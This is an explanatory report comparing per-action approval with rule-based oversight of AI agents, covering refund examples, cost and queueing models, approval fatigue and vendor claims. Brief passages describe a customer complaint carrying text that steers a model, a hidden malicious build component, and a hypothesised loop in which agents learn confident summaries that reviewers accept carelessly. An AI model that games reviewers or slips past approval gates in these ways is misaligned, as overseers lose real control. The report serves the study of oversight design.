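# Human-in-the-loop and human-in-the-flow oversight of AI: approving each action or approving the rules

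## What human-in-the-loop and human-in-the-flow mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, paying bills or editing files. An organisation that uses an agent needs some way for people to control the agent's actions. Under per-action approval, or human-in-the-loop oversight, the agent stops before an action and waits until a person allows or refuses it. Under rule approval, or human-in-the-flow oversight, people approve rules and limits in advance. The agent acts within those limits without waiting, and a person decides only on actions that fall outside them. Companies and researchers also use "human in the loop" for rule approval and several other arrangements, while "human in the flow" has hardly any established use.

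### A retailer's refunds

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day. It reads each customer's message, looks up the order and works out what the retailer owes. Looking up the order and paying the refund each require a tool call, which is a request by the agent for an outside program to do something. Permission systems allow or block individual tool calls, so the retailer can let look-ups run freely and put its controls on payments. CX Today's *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, a guide for customer-service departments, similarly distinguishes drafting a response from issuing a refund, and it begins its list of risky actions with refunds, credits and fee waivers.

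With per-action approval, the agent fills in the refund and stops. A clerk looks at the amount, the order and the agent's reason, then allows or refuses the refund. The clerks do this for all 1,000 requests.

With rule approval, the retailer's managers agree beforehand that refunds under $50, to the original card and within 30 days of purchase, run automatically. Clerks see only the rest. This is a rule, a standing instruction that sorts a class of actions into allow, ask or never. The $50 and the 30 days are thresholds, the values at which the outcome changes. A $32 refund on a kettle bought 12 days ago goes through without review, but a refund on the same kettle bought 41 days ago goes to a clerk, as does one on a $480 television. Sending an action to a person is called escalation. It also happens when no rule covers the case, such as when a customer asks for a replacement and half the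 money back. The managers might also put some actions, such as refunds larger than the purchase price, under "never" so that clerks don't have to consider them.

Suppose 200 of the day's 1,000 requests go to clerks. The escalation rate, the share of all actions sent to a person, is then 20%. The other 800 run without anyone reading them. To find out whether they should have run, the managers can have a clerk check an audit sample the next day, such as 40 of the 800 picked at random. The check comes too late to stop those 40 payments, but it can show the managers that their rule allows refunds they never meant to pay, and they can then change the rule.

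### What the person decides, when, and what silence means

A clerk deciding on a single refund has the order and the customer's complaint on the screen. A manager approving a rule for refunds has to imagine the cases it will cover, because most of them have not happened yet. A mistake by the clerk costs the retailer one refund, but a badly written rule repeats its error in every refund it covers until somebody notices.

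The clerk also decides during the agent's work, while the agent is halted, whereas the managers decide before the work begins. The workflow-software company Flowable, in *Human in the loop vs human on the loop*, describes approval of each action as synchronous, because the process pauses for the person, and holds whoever approved a decision accountable for it. In human-on-the-loop oversight, which Flowable describes as asynchronous, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in, and the supervisor is accountable for the whole set of decisions. A refund supervisor would watch payments go out on a screen and halt the agent if something looked wrong, even if nobody had approved any rules. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people oversee agents in scientific work, treats real-time monitoring as separate from steering an agent and from auditing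 it afterwards.

These arrangements perhaps differ most clearly in what happens when the person does nothing. If no clerk or supervisor turns up one day, the retailer with per-action approval refunds nobody, while the retailer with rule approval makes 800 refunds and holds 200. A human-on-the-loop system makes every refund the agent decides on. A fully autonomous agent would do the same, the only difference being that nobody was supposed to be watching it.

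| Arrangement | What the person decides | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Whether this refund goes out | As the agent is about to pay | The refund waits |
| Rule approval | Which refunds may run; later, the escalated ones | Before the agent starts, then at each escalation | Refunds within the rule run; the rest wait |
| Human-on-the-loop | Whether to interrupt | While the agent works | The refund runs |
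| Full autonomy | Nothing after handing over the task | Not applicable | The refund runs |

Making an agent wait, as in the entry "waits", takes some engineering. In a proposal for an internet standard on escalation, Sato points out that an agent authorised to act by itself has no built-in way to stop. Without a set procedure, it may go beyond its authority, stall without telling anyone or carry on with a task that has already ended. A designer can also change what happens to unanswered requests while changing little else. The retailer's software could start approving any refund that a clerk has left untouched for an hour, and the clerk's screen might look exactly as before.

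### Where the loop labels come from

Engineers drew this distinction long before there were AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The levels range from the person deciding and the computer carrying out the decision to the computer doing everything and deciding whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 and 6 matter most here. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action, tells the person in time to stop it, and goes ahead if they don't respond.

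However, the scale grades one decision at a time, so it has no level for a person who approves a rule. Under rule approval, the retailer operates at several levels at once. The $480 television is at level 5, and the $32 kettle is at level 7 or 8. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, while at level 8 it reports only if somebody asks.

Military writing about drones helped shape the current loop labels. In its 2009 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan*, the US Air Force expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) classified robotic weapons in a similar way. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and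 a human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

In machine learning, the phrase also took on a different meaning. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, traces its use from human gatekeepers, to crowds of online workers, to people whose preferences developers use as feedback for a model. Someone who labels training data never sees or approves what the finished system does. Ping Identity, an identity-software company, still counts labelling as human-in-the-loop, along with confirming a decision while the system runs and auditing it later.

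### One label, several arrangements

The label now covers almost any human contact with an AI system. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* requires that people take part "at some point in the AI workflow". *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is similarly broad and includes guidance, error correction and final decisions. Under these definitions, the clerk who clicks on every refund is in the loop, and so are the managers who approved the rule and have not looked at a refund since.

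Narrower definitions exist, but they disagree with one another. Prove AI, a company that builds tools for auditing AI, reports the categories of a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which human-in-the-loop means that the AI's action requires human approval. It then argues that at least four arrangements go by that name in practice. Its example is a bank's queue of money-laundering alerts:

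- An analyst approves the outcome of every alert before the bank closes it.
- The software closes alerts below a threshold and passes the exceptions to an analyst.
- The software closes everything, and a quality-control team later checks a sample.
- The software closes everything, and somebody signs off the batch, or a summary of it, at the end of the period.

Only approving every alert meets the survey's definition. Prove AI's argument shows that the label can be applied loosely, but it doesn't show how often firms do this, because Prove AI doesn't count how many banks run each version. It does propose a useful measure, the coverage ratio, which is the proportion of items that a human reviewed. The retailer's ratio is 1.0 under per-action approval and 0.24 under the rule, with 200 refunds escalated and 40 audited. If the managers raise the threshold from $50 to $200, fewer refunds reach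 a clerk and the ratio falls further, but a document could still describe the process as "human in the loop".

The labels are hardest to apply when a threshold picks out exceptions for a person to review. Tungsten Automation's *Human-in-the-Loop AI* presents this as the most common human-in-the-loop pattern, with the AI's own confidence score as the threshold. Prove AI classifies it as human-on-the-loop. Elementum AI, another software vendor, says it is not human-on-the-loop because nobody is monitoring in parallel. Elementum AI has the stronger argument, since a clerk who receives only the escalated refunds cannot see the others or intervene in them. But most refunds never wait for anyone, so the arrangement is not human-in-the-loop either. It is rule approval, which the in/on/out scheme does not include.

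Software vendors' use of the term "human in the loop" makes the distinction less clear still. Gumloop's *Human in the loop* describes a feature that pauses an AI agent when it tries to use a tool that requires approval and shows the user a summary of the proposed action. This is per-action approval, but which tool calls require it depends on rules the user has set. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide to the company's work-tracking software, uses the term for approvals, reviews of output and the escalation of uncertain decisions.

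The meaning of "human on the loop" has also begun to shift. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at a networking company illustrates the term with an agent that repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. and a person who reads the summary in the morning. This is review after the fact, and it doesn't meet the older military definition because nobody was in a position to step in during the repair.

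Research papers also use "human-in-the-loop" in another sense. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a human-in-the-loop approach as one in which a person can review and steer the agent's actions throughout execution. This description requires only that the person be able to intervene. If the agent does not wait for them, they would be on the loop in Flowable's terms.

Some critics would drop the phrase altogether. Dan Leiva, an adviser on customer-service AI, calls it "essentially a meaningless phrase" in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. He objects mainly that companies put a person in the loop without giving that person the authority to object. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues that discrete categories such as human-in-the-loop fit badly because authority shifts between people and AI by degrees, and that positions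 along several continua would describe it better. This is persuasive for an organisation as a whole, since the retailer can move its threshold from $50 to $60 without changing category. The distinction stays sharp for any single refund, though, because the payment system either waits for a clerk or pays.

Developers now recommend mixed systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises its customers to sort agent actions into those that run on their own, those that run while an operator is made aware, and those that need explicit approval because they are high-risk or irreversible. Software enforces this sorting as a rule before the agent can act, and a person still approves each action in the last group. In the companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that approving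 each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of work. They define human oversight as a combination of approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

### The term "human-in-the-flow"

"Human in the flow" is not a settled term, and its use as a name for approving rules has no clear origin. It rarely appears in print, and where it does, it means something else. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues*, a March 2026 column in a trade magazine on knowledge management, applies it to conversation. In the column's example, a family planning a trip to Mexico City tells the AI about its three children, one of whom dislikes crowds, and the itinerary changes with each reply. The columnist contrasts this with a person who only checks results for accuracy, and by the end prefers to speak of humans "in the dialogue". CXM's *HITL vs HOTL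 vs AI-in-the-Flow*, an article on customer service, uses the similar phrase "AI in the flow" for an AI that drafts and suggests within an employee's ordinary work while the employee remains accountable for the decision.

The closest match in substance uses different terms. *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, from the marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec, distinguishes a human "before the loop", who sets policies and guardrails, from a human "at the edge", who receives the exceptions while the agent handles routine cases. Rule approval needs both roles. At the retailer, the managers fill the first and the clerks fill the second.

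In this report, human-in-the-flow means only that people approve the rules, limits and escalation conditions in advance. The AI can then act within them without waiting for approval, and a person decides any case that meets an escalation condition or that the rules don't cover.

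## What approving each action costs, and when rules cost less

Whether approving each action or approving the rules takes less work depends mainly on how many actions the agent takes and how many of them still need a person's approval under the rules.

### The approval gate, step by step

Developers usually build the pause into the software that sits between an agent's model and its tools. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, documents the sequence in detail. For the $32 kettle refund at a retailer that approves every payment, the model first writes out the proposed tool call, with the amount and the order number. Before anything runs, the software compares the call with a list of tools that need approval. The payment tool is on the list, so the software halts the agent and saves its progress. The agent can resume from the same point a minute or a week later.

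The request then appears on the clerk's screen. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a request that contains little more than the tool's name and its inputs, such as the text of a command or the path and new contents of a file. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends adding the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, because review becomes a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action. This extra information makes decisions better informed but slower, because it takes time to read.

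Besides allowing or refusing a call, a clerk using LangChain's software can edit it, for instance by cutting the refund to $16, and can attach a reason to a refusal. The agent receives the reason and carries on, and it may try another way of doing the same thing, so one refusal can lead to a second request. LangChain advises reviewers to keep their edits small, since a large change can lead the model to change its approach and run the tool more than once, which in this case could mean paying the customer twice.

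Anthropic's interface also lets users approve a call and save a rule at the same time, so that matching calls skip the prompt in future. A clerk who chooses this option when reviewing a refund for one kettle moves all matching refunds from per-action approval to rule approval.

An action can also change while it waits for approval, so the system has to make sure that the action it runs is the one the person saw. OpenClaw is an agent system that can run commands on its user's computer. According to its *Exec approvals*, the software stores the exact command when it requests approval and rejects the run if the command has changed since. It also tries to tie the approval to the script file that the command would run, and blocks the run if that file has changed.

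Finally, the system logs the decision. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, their decision, and the times of the request and the response. The agent is paused between those two times.

### When nobody answers

Some systems wait for a reviewer to respond. Anthropic's interface can hold a request indefinitely, and a developer who expects a long delay can shut the program down and resume it later from the saved session. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, says its workflow service Step Functions can pause for up to a year. But AWS also lists approval workflows without time limits as a common mistake, because the agent stalls whenever reviewers are unavailable.

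Other systems treat silence as a refusal. By default, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval if it can't reach an approval screen. In software from Elastic, a search and security company, an approval step fails after 24 hours without a response unless the customer sets a different limit. A sample workflow in Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* also rejects the request after 24 hours. AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager when the time runs out, then falling back to a safe option, typically blocking the action, if nobody responds.

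Some systems can also be set to treat no response as approval. OpenClaw's users can change the default so that a command runs when nobody is reachable to approve it. Zapier, which sells software for automating work across web applications, lets the builder of a workflow choose whether a run ends when a review times out or continues without a response. If a retailer chose the second option, called "Skip and continue", its refunds would go out even if no clerk had looked at them.

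Refusing a request that nobody answers is usually the safer default for payments, but it has drawbacks. When a Zapier run ends because a request timed out, the user has to replay the entire run, and reviewers have to repeat every human review in it. In some cases, refusal is more dangerous than approval. Elastic gives the example of a request to disconnect a computer from the network after a security alert. If nobody answers, the computer stays connected.

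### Counting the minutes

Let N be the number of actions a day and s the minutes a person spends on each. Per-action approval takes this many minutes a day:

N × s

Rule approval starts with a one-off cost, F, for writing the rules and setting them up. After that, people spend time on escalations and audits. Let e be the escalation rate and s_e the minutes for each escalated action. Of the actions that run automatically, people audit a share a, at s_a minutes each. The daily cost is then:

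N × e × s_e + N × (1 − e) × a × s_a

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 refunds a day. If a clerk approves every refund, each one takes a minute. With a rule in place, 8% of refunds go to a clerk, who spends four minutes on each. A clerk also audits 2% of the rest, again spending four minutes on each, and setting up the rule takes 40 hours. These numbers are made up for illustration.

Approving each action takes 1,000 minutes a day. Under the rule, 80 escalations take 320 minutes and about 18 audits take 74, for a total of 394 minutes a day. The rule saves the retailer 606 minutes a day, or roughly ten hours of clerks' time, so it makes up for the 40 hours of setup in about four days.

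It can be more useful to count the repayment in refunds. The rule saves about 0.6 minutes on each one, so it needs nearly 4,000 refunds to recover 40 hours. A shop with 50 refunds a day would need 79 days. The result is also sensitive to the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Per-action approval, minutes a day | Rule approval, minutes a day | Days to repay setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 394 | 4 |
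| 20% escalated, 5% of the rest audited | 1,000 | 960 | 60 |
| 30% escalated | 1,000 | 1,256 | Never |
| 30 seconds for each refund under per-action approval | 500 | 394 | 23 |
| 50 refunds a day | 50 | 20 | 79 |

The second row uses the rates from the retailer's original example. That rule saves only 40 minutes a day. Each escalation costs four minutes where per-action approval would have cost one, so a rule that escalates too often loses what it saves on routine refunds. The two arrangements cost the same when

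e = (s − a × s_a) ÷ (s_e − a × s_a)

With the figures above, this is 0.92 ÷ 3.92, or about 23%. If the rule escalates more than that, approving every refund takes fewer minutes.

The 23% limit is based on the assumption that per-action approval averages one minute per refund, however many refunds are awkward. But if a refund takes four minutes because it is awkward, it should take that long under either arrangement. The 80 awkward refunds would then account for 320 of the original 1,000 minutes, and each routine refund would take about 44 seconds. In that case escalation adds no time, and the rule saves those 44 seconds on every routine refund, minus about five seconds for audits, whatever the escalation rate. The 23% limit matters where escalation itself creates work, for example because the clerk has to piece together what the agent was doing, or where clerks who approve everything give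 awkward refunds less time than they need.

Per-action approval also looks more efficient the less carefully people do it. At 15 seconds a refund, it would take 250 minutes a day, far less time than the rule, but 15 seconds is hardly enough to read a customer's complaint. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", which would look like time saved if only minutes were counted.

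Both arrangements need more clerks as the volume of refunds grows. At 10,000 refunds a day, approving each one would take about 21 clerks working eight-hour shifts, and approving the rule instead would take about eight. Each extra refund takes less clerk time under the rule, but the managers can keep the number of clerks fixed only by escalating or auditing a smaller share of refunds as the volume rises.

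### Why requests start to queue

Reviewing the refunds takes 1,000 minutes a day, but two clerks on eight-hour shifts have only 960 minutes between them, so they would fall 40 refunds further behind every day. Delays start well before the workload reaches the clerks' capacity, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others.

The usual measure is utilisation, written ρ (rho), which is the work arriving divided by the reviewers' capacity. For one reviewer, the simplest model in queueing theory assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average (strictly, that they follow an exponential distribution). If a review takes s minutes on average, the average wait before it begins is:

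s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

Suppose one clerk handles all the escalated refunds and a colleague does the audits. The 80 escalations take 320 of the clerk's 480 minutes, so utilisation is 67% and the average wait is eight minutes. If customers' behaviour changes and escalations rise by about a third, to 108, utilisation reaches 90% and the average wait more than quadruples to 36 minutes, even though the clerk still has 48 minutes free. At 114 escalations the average wait is 76 minutes. At 120 the clerk has no free time left and, in the model, the queue never settles.

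These are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty each morning may not reach them in a day. A burst of requests from several agents at once could make the waits longer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises customers to monitor the length of the queue so that they notice when reviews are piling up.

Waits also add up when an agent needs several approvals in sequence. If it needs ten, with an eight-minute wait for each, it waits 80 minutes in total, not counting the reviews themselves. The N × s formula leaves out this time because nobody is working during it.

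### A software company whose output outran its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized software company as its developers adopted AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. Code review is therefore a form of per-action approval, although the reviewer judges a finished piece of work rather than a single tool call.

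In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. To estimate the tools' effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Total output per active developer rose by more than that, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3.

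The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the same period, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. In the formula, N rose steeply and s should have risen too.

Reviewers gave the extra work less attention. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Nearly all of the added human review therefore consisted of approvals that leave no sign of scrutiny, though these weren't necessarily careless, since the code may have been fine.

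Completion times followed the same course. In 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion, but that threshold fell again in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. He et al. conclude that the company caught up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster.

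They found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not disproportionately followed by bug fixes. Some of the lost review may have added little. But these measures would miss an outage, or code that becomes hard to maintain two years later, and the study covers less than a year after the goal was set. It also covers only one company, which spent unusually heavily on AI, and doesn't compare the changes in review with those at another firm. The study is good evidence that output can grow faster than review, but weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

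Late in the period, the company began approving some pull requests automatically. He and colleagues recommend that companies set rules in advance for which changes may skip human review, and then monitor which code people no longer read.

### The work of writing and keeping rules

The 40 hours of setup in the refund example are for a manager who knows where refunds go wrong to draft the rule, an engineer to turn it into software, and someone to test it. If their time costs three times as much as a clerk's, the savings take 12 days to cover the setup cost instead of four.

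Drafting the rules is hard to delegate to a language model. AWS advises against letting a model make the final decision on which actions are low-risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the request. For example, a customer's complaint could contain text that steers the model towards calling the refund routine. AWS recommends fixed logic for that decision, so a person has to specify the conditions.

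Rules need testing because a rule can look right and still fail. In OpenClaw, a user can permit the program python3 to run only a script called safe.py. But if an older entry permits python3 without naming a script, python3 can still run any script until somebody deletes that entry. OpenClaw keeps a separate list of entries for each agent, so a company with several agents has several lists to check. The editing screen shows when each entry was last used, which helps with clearing out old ones.

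LangChain documents a subtler failure, which can occur when its software uses a condition to decide whether a call needs approval. The software checks the condition again when the agent resumes. Suppose the retailer requires approval once the day's refunds pass $5,000. A request arrives at 11:50 p.m., and a clerk refuses it at 12:10 a.m. By then the daily total has reset to zero, so the refund no longer needs approval, and the software pays it despite the refusal. LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times, but a retailer that tested its rule only during the day would not notice the problem.

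Rules need upkeep after launch. AWS recommends that customers reconfirm higher-risk permissions at set intervals, keep every permission easy to revoke, and adjust thresholds when they see signs of tired reviewers or wasted effort in the review records. It doesn't estimate how many hours this takes. If a manager at the large retailer spent five hours a week on it, the saving would fall from 606 minutes a working day to 546. For the shop with 50 refunds a day, the rule saves only about two and a half hours in a five-day week, so with the same five hours of upkeep it would take more time than having a clerk approve every refund.

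## How well people review a steady stream of requests

A clerk's 400th approval of the day may be far less careful than the first, a problem called approval fatigue. Counting the minutes spent on review doesn't measure this decline. A clerk may also read every word of a request and still allow a bad refund because the agent proposed it, which is called automation bias. The two failures have different causes.

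Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, until the reviewer approves them without checking. A clerk who thinks the refund agent is mediocre can still stop reading its requests by mid-afternoon because there have been so many.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. It grows with trust in the machine and can affect even the first request of the morning. For example, a clerk might see a $90 refund on a $60 order and allow it, assuming the AI agent must know about a delivery charge.

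A break or a shorter queue helps a tired reviewer but does little for one who trusts the agent too much and needs a reason to doubt it. The two problems are hard to tell apart in daily work because a long run of harmless requests both dulls attention and builds trust. Experiments can separate them by making the machine less reliable while keeping the workload small.

### Following a machine that is wrong

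*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the readers would find the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of the gap is due to the help that correct suggestions gave, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

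Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a system gets worse during use. They recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The instructions gave the system's validation accuracy as 96%, but it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

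The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, and in the last they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

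Half the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, while their final answers got worse. Fatigue is a poor explanation for the decline, because it would have made both worse. On balance, these participants changed correct answers to incorrect ones because the AI disagreed. They also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants came to question themselves before they questioned the AI.

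Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve people's accuracy overall, although the researchers had expected it to protect them from the AI's mistakes. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The trial was small and tested one task in isolation from the rest of a doctor's work. The AI also deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might come and go. The trial used only 40 recordings and offered a chance to rest halfway, so it is little help in predicting how well someone would review requests all day. It does show that a reviewer can have the evidence available, be able to judge it, and still defer to a machine that is always wrong.

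### What users do with permission prompts

Most evidence on approval fatigue in people who use agents comes from surveys and usage records, which are weaker evidence than experiments. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

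The interviews suggest how this happens. One practitioner stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would let the agent write it, run a test and release it without reading anything.

But people review some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they were more careful with requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% with requests they did not expect. Saving attention for risky actions makes sense if the reviewer can recognise them, but it works less well when a dangerous request looks like the many routine ones before it.

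Fatigue can also affect the rules when users can save a rule while approving a request. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect habit or a deadline. If a tired clerk approves 30 refunds to new bank accounts without paying attention, then accepts the software's proposed rule allowing all such refunds, later ones will go through without review.

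Anthropic's records cover far more people but contain less evidence of what they were thinking. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that manual review can become habitual, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

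You can't tell from an approval rate which of those explanations is right. Suppose 20 of a retailer's 1,000 refund requests are wrong and a clerk refuses 30. The clerk may have refused all 20 wrong requests and ten good ones, or 30 good requests and none of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 97% either way. To know how well the clerk is reviewing, the retailer needs the share of wrong requests that the clerk refuses.

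A separate Anthropic study, published in February 2026, looked at how people's habits change with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Among people who had used the agent for 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

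At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so much of the change came from people switching the prompts off and moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. Without prompts, they had to interrupt the agent to stop it, instead of refusing an action. The interruption rate would therefore rise even if experienced users were no more watchful, though the extra interruptions may also show that they kept watching. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product and leave.

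### When a prompt shows the command but not its effect

An alert and sceptical reviewer can still approve something harmful if the prompt leaves out what matters. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some reports described actual damage or leaks, while others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt gave the user too little information. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval, often because the user had turned on a setting called "YOLO mode". Some reports belong to both groups.

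A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine to a programmer, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Zhong and colleagues also describe a user who approves an ordinary command to build a program. A malicious component hidden in the project then reads the user's private login key and changes their settings. The prompt shows the build command but neither of these effects. Similarly, the clerk's screen could show a refund's order number and amount, $32, but not that the retailer already refunded the order yesterday.

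The 105 reports do not show how often human review fails. When a user refuses a harmful command, there is usually no damage to report, so public reports overrepresent the failures. In most of the 105, nobody looked at the individual action. The reports are evidence that people turn off prompts they find excessive, but much weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they read.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user has seen and accepted them. It still asks before the agent accesses sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user interactions than the usual arrangement and matched its success rate. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could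 see the effects of their own commands corrected the damage in eight. These results show that agents can use the information, but not whether people would review the final list of changes carefully. A long list could also be tiring.

### The dispute over repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks that people lose attention too quickly for repeated approval to be a reliable safeguard. People asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", he says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in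 which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

The comparison fits permission prompts well, since most of them are also harmless. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* adds that a decline in the quality of approvals can go unnoticed for much longer, because no serious incident forces an immediate correction. It also clarifies that Brandwine objects to high-speed human review but does not want to end human oversight. His argument rests on analogy and experience, though, and The Next Web's account includes no measurements of how quickly reviewers' performance declines.

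Amazon's alternative is largely rule approval. It prohibits destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrows that access for each task. Logs record which agent acted and for whom, and the person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. That responsibility may make the person more careful when setting up the agent, but stopping a deletion already under way depends on the limits.

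Companies that make this argument often sell related products. The Next Web reports similar views from executives at Google and Microsoft, which also sell agents. Through AWS, Amazon sells software that restricts and records what agents do, and ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes several more such products that Amazon launched at its annual conference. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Forrester advises customers to consider independent assurance when one provider supplies both the agents' infrastructure and the controls. Anthropic says that auto mode, in which an AI model screens actions in place of the user, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. It also says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. A vendor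 that benefits when agents run for longer has a reason to favour fewer interruptions, so its safety comparison needs independent checking.

Brandwine's argument could still be right despite the commercial interest, and Amazon's own practice is less one-sided than Brandwine's remarks suggest. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) cites an AWS report that advises companies to begin with human approval and give an agent more freedom only after it proves reliable. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an incident in which it lost orders. These practices are consistent with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer who examines a change before release has a very different job from someone who clicks through several prompts a minute.

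Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that overseers lose attention but blame how developers and employers have designed the job. Users have to supervise an agent while trying to get work done, and follow plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them. Long use of automation also weakens the skills they need to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

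Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train agents on them, careless approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to accept, which give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop in a working product.

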